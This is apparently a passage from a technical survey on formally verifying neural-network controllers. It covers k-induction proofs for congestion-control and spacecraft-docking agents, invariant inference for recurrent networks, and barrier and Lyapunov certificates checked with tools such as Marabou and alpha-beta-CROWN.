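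One liveness property requires Aurora to eventually lower its rate if conditions stay poor, with packets leaving at least twice as fast as they arrive. whiRL searched for a loop of states in which conditions are poor and the rate does not fall. It found none for k up to 8 and timed out after 24 hours at k = 9. That search could not have proved the property, and it misses runs that violate the property without repeating a state. whiRL 2.0 instead checked whether there are k consecutive states of this kind, starting from any state. For k = 5 it found none, after about 4.5 hours, so under poor conditions Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. This result is stronger than the original liveness property and, like any property with a deadline, it is a safety property.

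| Claim | Bounded checks by Eliyahu and colleagues | k-induction by Amir and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent | counterexample at k = 2 | proof at k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor | no violation up to k = 8 | proof at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve does not stay at the lowest resolution if conditions are excellent | counterexamples for every k from 2 to 8 | not attempted |
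| Pensieve avoids high resolution if conditions are poor | no violation from k = 2 to 8 | proof at k = 1, in about 20 minutes, for a narrower claim |

The results in the first row contradict each other. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until the rate reaches the minimum. Repeating such a loop gives a run of any length in which the rate never rises, so the k-induction query should fail for every k. Yet Amir and colleagues report proving the property as the earlier paper formulated it, and say the earlier tool could not verify it. The two papers most likely used separately trained networks, since both results can't be true of the same network and the same model.

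The Aurora proofs avoid the usual obstacle to k-induction, unreachable states, because Eliyahu and colleagues treat every state as initial. They reason that a congestion controller must handle whatever conditions it encounters. The Pensieve proof makes even less use of the closed loop, because k = 1 in this tool's numbering means a single decision. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download, and its formal statement rules out only the highest of six resolutions.

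Amir and colleagues analysed DeepRM without induction. They proved within seconds that, for any values of the processor and memory use inputs, the network rates "schedule job 2" above "wait" when the queue holds identical jobs. DeepRM therefore tries to start a job even when the cluster has nothing free. This proof of bad behaviour is more informative than the individual counterexamples that Eliyahu and colleagues had found.

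whiRL 2.0 also has a search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user fixes a range of inputs, and a binary search finds the tightest bound on the output that the verifier can prove, such as the most that Aurora will ever lower its rate in one decision under excellent conditions. These are claims about one pass through the network. They turned out to be useful for comparing controllers: retrained copies of Aurora with similar rewards had quite different bounds. In some copies the undesirable decisions depended on the proportion between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and in others on their absolute size.

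Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) object in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that tools like whiRL check behaviour only around situations an expert picks by hand. They compare the network's decisions on two related inputs across its whole operating range, for example to test whether a higher loss rate can make Aurora send faster. This covers far more inputs, but it compares only two separate decisions and doesn't show where a sequence of decisions leads.

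### Docking a spacecraft

The most detailed k-induction results for a physical controller are for one that steers a small spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that the spacecraft eventually enters a square around the target, with |x| and |y| at most 0.35 metres. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities. For a fixed time step, the equations of motion are linear in the state and the thrust, so a verifier can handle them exactly.

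The distance to the target is the natural candidate for a quantity that runs down. But a spacecraft that starts out moving away must brake before it can approach, so the distance may rise at first. Let D be |x| + |y| and let V be the same sum for the two velocities. Mandal and colleagues chose this progress property:

after k steps, D has fallen by more than ε, or V has fallen by more than ε.

If the condition holds in every state, the spacecraft must at some point move closer. If D never decreased, V would have to keep falling by more than ε each time, and after V/ε such falls it would be negative, which is impossible. This is a looser use of the term k-induction than the definition above, since the check assumes nothing about the states in between. It amounts to Floyd's decreasing quantity with k steps allowed for each decrease.

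The check covered positions within 25 metres of the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues divided this box into 25 regions, tried increasing values of k from 1 up to 20 in each, and subdivided a region whenever Marabou timed out. This produced 71 regions, and they found a proof for each. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12, with a mean of 5 and a median of 3. The median region took 1.8 seconds, the slowest took 72 minutes, and all 71 together took just under four hours. Regions near the target were the hardest. Simulated runs from random starting points agreed with the proofs.

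### What the docking proof leaves open

The progress property does not imply docking. A spacecraft circling the target on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide never arrives, but from every point on the ellipse it will later be closer or slower, so the progress property holds with a suitable k for each point. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge this gap and name a second property that they left unproved: once the spacecraft is moving towards the target, it gets closer by more than ε within some number of steps.

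Even together, the two properties as written would not be enough. A run in which D alternates between 10 and 9 while V alternates between 1 and 2 satisfies the first property because V falls whenever D rises, and the second because D falls by 1 whenever it falls. Neither property prevents the spacecraft from undoing its progress, so a complete proof would have to rule that out as well.

The argument also requires the progress property to hold in every state the spacecraft visits, but nothing shows that the spacecraft stays in the tested box. Some runs certainly leave it, since a spacecraft at the edge moving outward at 0.2 metres per second crosses the edge immediately, whatever the controller does. The box's velocity bounds are also tight, because the task's speed limit rises with distance and allows about 0.25 metres per second at 25 metres. The argument lacks an inductive invariant that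 lies inside the box.

A smaller problem is that the progress property must be false when the spacecraft is at rest at the target, where D = V = 0 and neither can fall, and in states very close to that one. Docking only requires progress outside the square, so the square could be excluded without harm, but the description of the regions includes neither an exclusion nor a value for ε. The k-induction study also doesn't prove that the spacecraft stays within the speed limit. In separate work on the same task, Mandal and colleagues proved both safety and arrival using certificates (functions of the state), which a later section covers.

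### Training a controller for verification

The proofs above are for a controller that Mandal and colleagues redesigned for verification. The original had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verifying it took a long time, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft begins almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the target, moves steadily away, and turns around only after many steps. A faster verifier would not have helped, because the fault is in the controller's behaviour.

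They then changed several things at once:

- The hidden layers shrank from 256 neurons to 20, with ReLU in place of tanh, which Marabou handled less well.
- The controller no longer received its speed and the speed limit as extra inputs, because reacting to the limit could produce irregular paths.
- The reward for approaching the target now used D, the same distance as in the progress property, and rose more steeply close to the target.
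- Training runs started within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and had to get within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.

From the same starting state, the new controller flies almost straight to the target. Mandal and colleagues made the changes together, so the study doesn't establish how much each contributed. The smaller network must account for much of the reduction in time, because twelve steps involve 480 hidden neurons with the new controller and 6,144 with the old one. But the disappearance of the counterexamples is probably due more to the reward, which now rewards the controller for doing what the proof requires. The easier starting positions are a concession, and Mandal and colleagues describe the return to larger distances as ongoing work.

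Eliyahu and colleagues drew similar lessons from whiRL. They had to replace Aurora's tanh units with ReLU and retrain it before they could check it. They also advise against inputs that depend on each other nonlinearly, such as Pensieve's download times and throughputs, because the dependence is hard to express in a verifier. Longer training alone did not help in their tests. When they checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes, the properties that held at the end already held after the first, and the others never did.

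A controller may not need retraining from scratch if only part of its behaviour is wrong. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from a trained controller that fails closed-loop verification and examines how to modify it so that it passes.

### Attempts that failed on the same task

Before settling on D, Mandal and colleagues tried polar coordinates, which make the true distance a single variable and simplify the progress property. They trained a controller with polar inputs, but the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the piecewise-linear approximations needed for the verifier were too complex to use.

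They also tried to prove arrival by set propagation, k steps at a time. They could not find a forward chain of sets that ended inside the docking square. Working backwards from the square, they needed sets whose states all lead into the previous set, and they struggled to find sets large enough for the chain to reach the starting states.

The third attempt used a smaller range of positions, within 10 metres along each axis, and divided it into a grid of cells, each covering a range of positions and velocities. Marabou determined which cells a spacecraft could enter next from each cell. If the resulting graph had no cycles and no path out of the grid, every run would have to end at the target, but it had both cycles and paths out. Dividing the cells further only produced longer cycles, and every cell had a path leading out of the grid.

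Many of these paths are artefacts of the grid. An arrow from cell A to cell B means that some state in A leads to B, and an arrow from B to C means that some state in B leads to C, but the states in B that are reached from A may not be the ones that lead to C. In one example, the spacecraft approaches the target for three cells, then one velocity changes sign and a path leads away again, though no actual run has to follow it. Removing that path would require cells small enough to separate these two groups of states. The state has two positions and two velocities, so halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 16.

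## Inferring invariants for recurrent networks

An invariant for a recurrent network can be a list of bounds on its memory values. A template fixes the form of these bounds in advance and leaves only some constants to find. Jacoby and colleagues used bounds that are linear in time, so that before step t a memory value is at most α(t − 1) for some constant α, with a similar bound from below. Their tool RnnVerify generates candidate values for the constants and checks each candidate with a network verifier.

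### Removing the loop

Take the memory cell from the first section, h' = ReLU(h + u), with inputs between −3 and 3 and a memory that starts at 0. The output equals the new memory value, and the claim is that it never reaches 16 in the first five steps. RnnVerify proceeds as follows:

1. It disconnects the memory and turns it into an ordinary input m. What remains is a feedforward network that computes ReLU(m + u).
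2. It adds an input t for the time step. No neuron reads t, which appears only in the constraints.
3. It proposes a bound, such as m ≤ 3(t − 1).
4. It checks that the bound is inductive. At t = 1 the memory is 0, so initiation holds. For consecution, the verifier assumes −3 ≤ u ≤ 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) and must prove that ReLU(m + u) ≤ 3t.
5. It checks the claim. With the same assumptions and 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, the verifier must prove that ReLU(m + u) is below 16. It is, because m is at most 12 and the output therefore at most 15.

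The network in both checks is only one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the claim covers.

A proof found this way holds for the recurrent network because every value the memory can have at time t satisfies the bound. RnnVerify can't refute a claim, however, because when the check in step 5 fails, the verifier may have picked a memory value that satisfies the bound but that no input sequence produces.

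### Searching for the constant

If step 4 fails, the bound is too tight and α must rise. If step 4 succeeds but step 5 fails, the bound is too loose and α must fall. For a single cell, α can therefore be found by binary search. Suppose the search starts with the range 0 to 8. It first tries 4, which is inductive but only limits the output to 4·4 + 3 = 19, which is too weak. It then tries 2, which is not inductive because an input of 3 at the first step takes the memory above 2. Next it tries 3, which passes both checks. Any α with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 would pass, and this range narrows as the claimed limit approaches the true maximum of 15.

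RnnVerify handles several layers from the bottom up, using the bounds already proved for the lower layers. The paper's example has two layers of one cell each, and the second cell adds up the outputs of the first. The first cell's output at step t can be 3t, so the second cell can hold 3 + 6 + 9 and so on, which grows as the square of the time. Jacoby and colleagues bound the second cell's memory by 9(t − 1) and use this to show that the network's output stays below 60 for five steps. The coefficient 9 is (3 + 3·5)/2, where 5 is the number of steps, so 20 steps would give 31.5.

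This bound is true for five steps, but it is not inductive. At t = 4 the two bounds allow memories of 9 and 27. An input of 3 then produces outputs of 12 and 39, and 39 exceeds the next step's bound of 36. In an actual run, the second memory is at most 18 at that point. RnnVerify's check would therefore reject the constant 9. The smallest constant that passes is 12, which only limits the output to 63, so the linear template can't prove this claim even though the true maximum is 45. A quadratic bound, 3t(t − 1)/2, is inductive at every step and would prove it. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear templates mainly because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

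### Several cells in one layer

Cells in the same layer read each other's memories, so none of their bounds can come first. In an example adapted from the paper, a layer has two cells,

a' = ReLU(a + b − u), b' = ReLU(b − a + u),

with inputs between −3 and 3 and a horizon of three steps. Try a ≤ 8(t − 1) and b ≤ 0. The bound on a passes its check, since 8(t − 1) + 0 + 3 is at most 8t. The bound on b fails, because b can be 3 after one step. Raising its constant to 3 repairs it. But the check for a relied on b ≤ 0 and now gives 8(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 25 at t = 3, one more than the 24 allowed. Fixing b has broken a.

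The constants 9 and 3 pass together. For a horizon of T steps, the constant for a must be at least 3T, so a longer horizon loosens the bound even at early steps. Binary search on one constant at a time no longer works well, because changing one constant may invalidate a bound that had already passed.

RnnVerify instead searches for all the constants of a layer at once with a mixed-integer linear program that minimises the total gap between upper and lower bounds. The solver either returns constants that work or shows that the template has none. The program must list every time step up to the horizon, which reintroduces some dependence on the horizon's length, but it covers one layer rather than the whole network. If the program became too large, one could include only some of the steps and add others when the verifier rejects the result. If the bounds are inductive but too weak, the tool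 runs the solver again and requires every bound to be slightly tighter. Jacoby and colleagues also tried changing one constant at a time without a solver, which took less computation per attempt but more attempts.

### What RnnVerify proved

The main test used six networks that identify a speaker from a voice signal. Each has 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers, five memoryless layers of 32 neurons and 20 outputs, one per speaker. Of the roughly 220 neurons in each network, two to eight have memory. Jacoby and colleagues chose 25 inputs, held each constant over time, and allowed every coordinate to vary by up to 0.01 at every step. They then checked whether such a change could raise the runner-up's score to that of the top speaker at the last step. Across the six networks and horizons from 2 to 20 steps, this gave 2,850 queries.

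RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and left 931 undecided. The median query took 5.4 seconds and the slowest took 95 minutes. The proof rate varied widely between networks. For each network, the table gives the number of proofs out of 25 at four horizons and the total out of 475.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All horizons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
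| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4, then 4 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Half of the proofs come from the two smallest networks. On the network with eight units in a single layer, the method proved 13% of the queries, and 25 of those 64 proofs cover only two steps. It did much better on the network with the same eight units divided between two layers, as one would expect if interdependent constants are the obstacle, but comparing two trained networks isn't enough to confirm this. The proofs also establish less than the word "robust" suggests, because each compares only the top speaker with the runner-up, and the other 18 speakers could in principle overtake both.

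The comparison with unrolling used a seventh, smaller network with one hidden layer, because the program by Akintunde and colleagues could not handle the others. Both tools proved every query, but the time for unrolling rose steeply with the number of steps. In a separate run on this network with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had produced no answer after 24 hours. This is good evidence that RnnVerify's running time depends little on the number of steps, but not that the method scales to larger memories, where the table shows it performing poorly.

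In a few cases, the number of proofs rose with the horizon instead of falling. Jacoby and colleagues traced this to numerical instability in the solver or the verifier.

### A bound that grows with time

All 2,850 queries have a fixed last step. Over an endless run, a bound such as m ≤ 3(t − 1) can only prove claims whose limit also grows with t, such as "the output at step t is at most 3t". This limitation is unavoidable for the single cell, as the first section showed, but for many other cells it is a weakness of the template.

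With a weight w on the memory, the update is h' = ReLU(w·h + u), and the inputs are again between −3 and 3. The table compares the largest value the memory can have before step 20 with the best bound of the form α(t − 1).

| Weight w | True maximum | Best linear bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | just under 6 | 57 |
| 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 1.1 | about 153 | none exists |

With w = 0.5, the memory keeps half of its content at each step and never exceeds 6. The bound h ≤ 6 is inductive, since 0.5·6 + 3 = 6, but the template can't express it. The template's line starts at 0, and its slope must be at least 3 because the first input can take the memory to 3. Jacoby and colleagues report the same effect in their experiments, where they attribute the falling number of proofs to bounds that loosen with time while the neurons' values typically do not grow much. With w = 1.1, the memory grows exponentially,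 and the template fails once the horizon is long enough. An inductive bound over ten steps requires α = 30, and no α works for eleven.

Adding a constant term, so that the bound reads α(t − 1) + β, would admit h ≤ 6 with α = 0, and the formula would still be linear. (A later section covers networks built so that such a constant bound is certain to exist.)

In its original form the template gives a constant bound only if that bound is 0, which is occasionally enough. Hosseini and colleagues describe a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and one memory cell,

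z' = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z), starting at z = 0.

The value of z stays at 0 because the first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, but interval propagation raises the upper bound on z by 1 at each step. The guess z ≤ 0 passes the consecution check immediately, because a complete verifier handles the whole step without losing the connection between the two ReLUs. This is an advantage of checking a guessed bound over computing a bound step by step.

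Zhang and Xu write that invariant inference scales better than unrolling but may give inconclusive results because approximation errors accumulate. RnnVerify's results can be inconclusive, but its errors come from the template, not from passing an approximate set from one step to the next.

### Growing a polytope until it closes

Another way to get a bound that doesn't depend on the time step is to start from a set of states and enlarge it until no step leaves it. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), do this with polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat faces. They take a polytope of memory states and compute all states one step later. If any of these fall outside the polytope, they enlarge it to include them and repeat, until no step leaves the polytope or it reaches an unsafe state. To enlarge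 it, they move each face outwards just far enough to include the new corners, then cut the result down to the smallest box that contains both sets.

A closed polytope is an inductive invariant for any number of steps, as long as the inputs stay within the same range. This method could find a constant bound for the cell with w = 0.5, but the enlargement may never finish. Starting from 0, the upper bound becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching 6 without reaching it in exact arithmetic. A guess of [0, 10] would have closed immediately, because the next set, [0, 8], lies inside it.

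Program analysers typically use widening, which deliberately enlarges the set more than necessary so that the procedure must stop. Zhang and colleagues considered it but feared that the resulting sets would be too large to prove anything. The tightest choice, the smallest convex set containing both polytopes, takes more computation and may also never stop. Moving the faces is a compromise that often works but isn't guaranteed to stop.

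Their networks perform a task from neuroscience, in which a subject watches moving dots on a screen and reports whether they drift left or right on average. The network has seven memory units and runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 in which it must respond. The inputs differ between phases, so each invariant covers only one phase. The main claim is that if all the evidence lies in a given range on one side, the network chooses that side.

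Zhang and colleagues tested 30 such ranges with a limit of 100 minutes each. Their method settled 27 with invariants and 23 without them. Simple interval arithmetic was enough for 19 of the 30, so the invariants mattered in the harder cases. Of the eight hard ranges of positive evidence, the method settled all eight with invariants and four without. NNV, the star-set tool, settled none of these eight in its exact mode and three in its approximate mode.

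The result was reversed on the three hard ranges of negative evidence, where NNV settled each in about half a second and the polytope methods settled none. The polytopes there had around 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Star sets avoided this difficulty because they do not list their faces. But checking whether one set lies inside another requires the faces, so replacing polytopes with star sets would not remove the problem. A second claim was that one early piece of contrary evidence can't reverse the choice. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases of this claim, and exact star sets settled 29.

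The argument from a closed polytope is sound for the network, but the program that computes the polytopes works with rounded numbers. Zhang and colleagues believe the rounding errors are insignificant and mention a solver precision of about 10⁻⁸. They also tried Spacer, a model checker that uses exact arithmetic. It proved versions of the main claim but took more than 20 hours.

### Recurrent controllers in a closed loop

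An invariant for a recurrent controller must cover the plant's state as well as the controller's memory. Hosseini and Lomuscio gave the first sound algorithm for proving that such a system stays in a set C of safe states forever. The algorithm computes a set containing every action the network could take at any time if its observations come from C. It then checks that none of these actions can move the system from a state in C to a state outside C.

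This removes the memory from the problem, but also the link between what the controller observes and what it does. A controller that balances a pole pushes left in some safe states and right in others, so both pushes are in the set of actions. The check must then allow for a push in the wrong direction when the pole is about to leave C. The proof can succeed only if C is safe under every action in the set from every state, so it makes little use of how the controller chooses between actions. The two-page abstract that presents the algorithm reports no experiments.

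Hosseini and colleagues analyze the plant's state and the memory together, using two searches. One starts from the initial states and applies the closure test described earlier. The other starts from every possible state and memory value and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. From step k onward, the system is inside the k-th of these sets, whatever its initial state. If that set contains no bad state and the first k steps from the initial states are also safe, the claim holds for all time, which amounts to k-induction without an induction hypothesis.

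The second search can succeed where the closure test never does, such as on x' = x/2 with x starting in [0.9, 1]. If the possible states are those in [−10, 10], then four steps from any state bring x between −0.625 and 0.625, so x ≤ 1 holds from then on, and the first four steps are easy to check. The search depends on the starting state's influence fading. It fails on the accumulating cell h' = ReLU(h + u) because the set of possible memory values doesn't shrink.

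The test of unbounded safety used a cart balancing a pole, with three recurrent controllers and four limits on the pole's angle, from π/40 to π/10 (4.5 to 18 degrees). The cart also had to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The search went up to nine steps and had 10,000 seconds for each case. The controller with one layer of 16 memory units violated all four limits. For the controller with two layers of 16, the tool established that the pole stays balanced indefinitely, taking between 5 and 12 seconds per limit.

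For a single layer of 32 units, the tool found a closed set after three steps for the tightest limit, in 41 seconds, but timed out for two of the three looser limits. A pole that stays within π/40 also stays within π/30, and the closed set does not depend on the limit, so one success should have settled all four cases. The paper does not explain the difference.

These are among the few proofs about a controller with memory that hold for all time. They apply to a cart that starts at the centre with the pole upright. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric equations of motion with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proofs concern the approximate system.

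### Learning an automaton instead

If a recurrent network reads symbols from a finite alphabet and accepts or rejects each string, one can try to replace it with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and one transition per state and symbol. Checking an automaton is easy because a program can list all its reachable states, and that list is an inductive invariant. The difficulty is showing that the result also holds for the network.

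Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the automaton while they build it. The specification is itself an automaton that defines which strings the network may accept, for example only documents in which a closing tag eventually follows every opening tag. A classical learning algorithm, L*, queries the network on selected strings and builds a candidate automaton. If the candidate accepts a forbidden string, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the program has found a genuine error. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the disagreement to correct the candidate. If the candidate accepts no forbidden string, the program tests random strings to see whether the network accepts any that the candidate rejects.

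A counterexample is certain, because the network itself accepted the string. The answer "property satisfied" is statistical and means that, with high confidence, a random string has only a small probability of being one that the network wrongly accepts. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used 0.0005 both as the bound on this probability and as the allowed chance that the bound is wrong.

They trained 30 networks on the languages of random automata and checked 138 specifications. The new method found errors in 109 cases, taking 21 seconds on average. Random testing alone took 92 seconds but found errors in 122 cases, so in at least 13 cases the new method either approved a faulty network or reached its ten-minute limit. Its counterexamples were much shorter than those from random testing, averaging 11 symbols against 111. Learning a complete automaton before checking it took 444 seconds on average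 and found errors in only 30 cases, partly because the automata were far larger (319 states against 26).

The statistical guarantee is weakest on long runs, where an invariant would be most useful. The random strings end with a fixed probability after each symbol, so long ones are rare. If the average length is 99, fewer than one string in 20,000 has 1,000 symbols or more. A network that wrongly accepted every string that long would still satisfy the guarantee at the 0.0005 level.

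Loops in the automaton help to find errors in long strings. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the string a, b, c, e, e, whose first four symbols formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated those four symbols up to 100 times, and the network accepted every resulting string. They found similar families of errors for 81 of the 109 counterexamples, using the automaton to choose which strings to test and running the network to confirm each error.

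Turning an approval into a proof requires showing that the automaton accepts every string that the network accepts. An invariant could show this by pairing each automaton state with a region of memory values in a way that every symbol preserves, but finding such regions is the original problem again. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) removes the need for a finite alphabet and learns an automaton from recorded runs of the network, with a guarantee that the automaton covers those runs. But a finite set of recorded runs can't by itself rule out different behaviour in other runs.

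*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probabilistic verification instead of worst-case proofs for recurrent controllers. It argues that exact verification requires too much computation and is poorly suited to decisions that depend on history. The analysis accounts for which memory values are feasible under the trained controller, but an inductive invariant must include every such value.

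## Barrier and Lyapunov functions as invariants for neural controllers

The previous section was mostly about finding invariants that are boxes or polytopes. A function of the state can describe more flexible shapes through its level sets. Here, a level set is the set of all states where the function is at most some number c. Control engineers have reasoned with such functions for more than a century, and a neural network can represent one. Researchers call a function that proves a property this way a certificate.

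A barrier function B proves safety if B is at most β in every initial state, B is above β in every bad state, and every step from a state with B ≤ β leads to another such state. The set of states with B ≤ β then satisfies initiation, exclusion and consecution, so it is an inductive invariant. The cersyve problems in the 2026 competition are checks of this kind, where the barrier function is the network that marks out the safe states.

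A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step until the state reaches the target. Because V never rises, its sublevel sets {x : V(x) ≤ c} are invariants too, but the decrease also proves progress toward the target. The usual condition is V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where x′ is the next state and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state approaches the target but may never reach it exactly.

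The two-variable example from the first section (x′ = ReLU(y), y′ = ReLU(x)/2) needs one function to prove safety and another to prove progress. Let B be the larger of x and y. No step raises B, so the level set B ≤ 1 proves that x never exceeds 1. But B stays at 1 on the step from (1, 1) to (1, 1/2), so it doesn't prove progress. Now let V be the larger of x and √2·y. For non-negative x and y, each step divides V by exactly √2, so V falls from at most √2 to below 0.01 in 15 steps. But V can't prove that x never exceeds 1, because any level set of V that contains the starting point (1, 1) also contains states with x = √2.

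In continuous time, the conditions concern rates of change. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a barrier function h that is positive inside the safe set and 0 on its boundary. Its rate of change must be at least −a·h for some positive constant a, so the maximum rate at which h can fall shrinks to 0 as the state approaches the boundary. A control barrier function meets a weaker condition: at every safe state, some permitted control input satisfies this inequality. This proves that a safe action exists, but not that a particular network chooses it.

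### Reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states

The docking task requires both kinds of proof, one for arrival and one for the speed limit, and the k-induction study completed neither. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, proved arrival and safety together with a reach-while-avoid certificate. In the version that Mandal and colleagues give in their k-induction paper, this is a function V with four constants, where α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, such that:

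- V ≥ γ in every state;
- V ≤ β in every initial state;
- from every state outside the goal with V ≤ β, one step lowers V by at least ε;
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state.

V starts at β or less and falls by at least ε at each step until the run reaches the goal, so after t steps without reaching it, V is at most β − tε. Since V can't go below γ, the run must enter the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps. Until then V never exceeds β, which is less than α, so the run never passes through an unsafe state.

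The guarantee ends when the spacecraft reaches the goal. The decrease condition exempts goal states, so the next step from one could lead to an unsafe state. The level set V ≤ β is therefore an inductive invariant only if the run stops at the goal. Stopping there is reasonable for docking, but a drone that has to keep hovering needs a condition that still holds at the target.

The step bound is also too loose to serve as a deadline. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, so even if V ranged only from 0 to 1, the bound would be ten million steps. In their simulations, controllers with two layers of 16 or 32 neurons averaged 50 to 59 steps.

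### Training the controller and the certificate together

A certificate is hard to write down by hand, so researchers usually train one together with the controller, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. For the docking task it works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial controller.
2. Further training adjusts the controller and V together on sampled states, until the loss is 0. One term of the loss is ReLU(V(x′) − V(x) + ε + δ), which is 0 only if V falls by at least ε + δ.
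3. The verifier Marabou searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If Marabou finds one, the program adds several states near it to the training data and returns to step 2. If Marabou proves that there are none, the loop ends.

The margin δ allows for slightly worse behaviour between the sampled states. Mandal and colleagues chose it so that training targeted a decrease of 10⁻⁴, while the verifier required only 10⁻⁷. They also added states near each counterexample, because training on the counterexample alone might correct the network only at that point.

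The proof depends only on the last check, so haphazard training doesn't make it less valid. But nothing guarantees that the loop ends. When it doesn't, the controller may be unsafe, V may be too small a network to express a suitable function, or the training may have needed more time.

### Certificates for docking

The controller is the same size as in the k-induction study, and the certificate has two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The spacecraft starts at rest somewhere in a square around the target. A state is unsafe if it breaks the speed limit or lies more than a metre outside the starting square. The speed limit contains square roots, so Mandal and colleagues replaced it with a slightly stricter piecewise-linear condition that Marabou can handle.

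Safety was harder to achieve than docking. In simulations run before any certificates were trained, six of seven controllers of different sizes docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of runs that obeyed the speed limit varied from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to size.

Plain reach-while-avoid certificates rarely worked. Mandal and colleagues therefore used a method they call filtering, which fixes V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states and uses the network's output for all other states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and a step into the goal counts as progress regardless of what the network outputs there. The verifier still has to prove that no step from the level set leads to an unsafe state.

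For larger starting squares, they chained certificates. The first controller takes the spacecraft from a small square to the target. The next one starts from a larger square and only has to bring the spacecraft into the first certificate's level set, where the first controller takes over. This handover is sound because the guarantee covers every state with V ≤ β, including states where the spacecraft is moving, not just the initial ones. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of five, each limited to 12 hours. For chains, it counts attempts at the last stage.

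| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| within 1 m along each axis | 1 | 5 | not tried |
| within 2 m | 0 | 5 | not tried |
| within 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 (two stages) |
| within 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two or three stages) |
| within 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two to four stages) |
| within 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 (five stages) |

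The five-stage chain took 5.7 hours, summing the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The first stage succeeded in only two of its five attempts. The k-induction proofs covered a larger area, but only the certificates prove that the spacecraft docks, and they do so for its discrete-time model. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies the same type of certificate to systems made of several connected parts.

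A designer can also build the decrease of V into the control law. Wang, Armellin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Stable Optimal Guidance for Spacecraft Close-Proximity Operations*, do this for a spacecraft with the same linearised equations of motion. The thruster points in the direction that lowers V fastest and uses the smallest throttle that achieves the required rate of decrease. V is positive by construction, so training can concentrate on imitating time-optimal or fuel-optimal flights. If the required throttle exceeds what the engine can deliver, the decrease condition fails. Wang and colleagues tested the design in simulation, which is weaker evidence than a check of every state.

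### Checking the decrease condition

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, can check certificates for nonlinear systems that Marabou can't handle directly. Write g for one step of the closed loop. The verifier has to prove that

F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x))

is never negative on a box of states. It treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one large computation and encloses each operation between two linear functions. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle described earlier, and the lower line passes through 0 with any slope between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, the program combines these lines into a single bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds throughout the box.

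A linear function has its minimum over a box at a corner, so the program can quickly check whether this bound is ever negative. If it isn't, the box is finished. Otherwise, branch-and-bound splits the box in two and computes new bounds, which are tighter because a shorter piece of a curve is closer to a straight line. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program also uses gradients to search for counterexamples, both before splitting and on the smaller boxes.

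The region around the target equilibrium is the hardest to verify because F is 0 at the equilibrium. For example, let x′ = x/2, V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1. The condition is then 0.9|x| ≥ |x|/2, which is true for every x. On an interval [l, u] with l > 0, bounding the two sides separately proves the condition only if 0.9l ≥ u/2, so u can be at most 1.8 times l. The intervals must therefore shrink as they approach 0. Covering the range from 1 down to a millionth takes 24 of them, and this method can't prove the condition on any interval that contains 0 in its interior.

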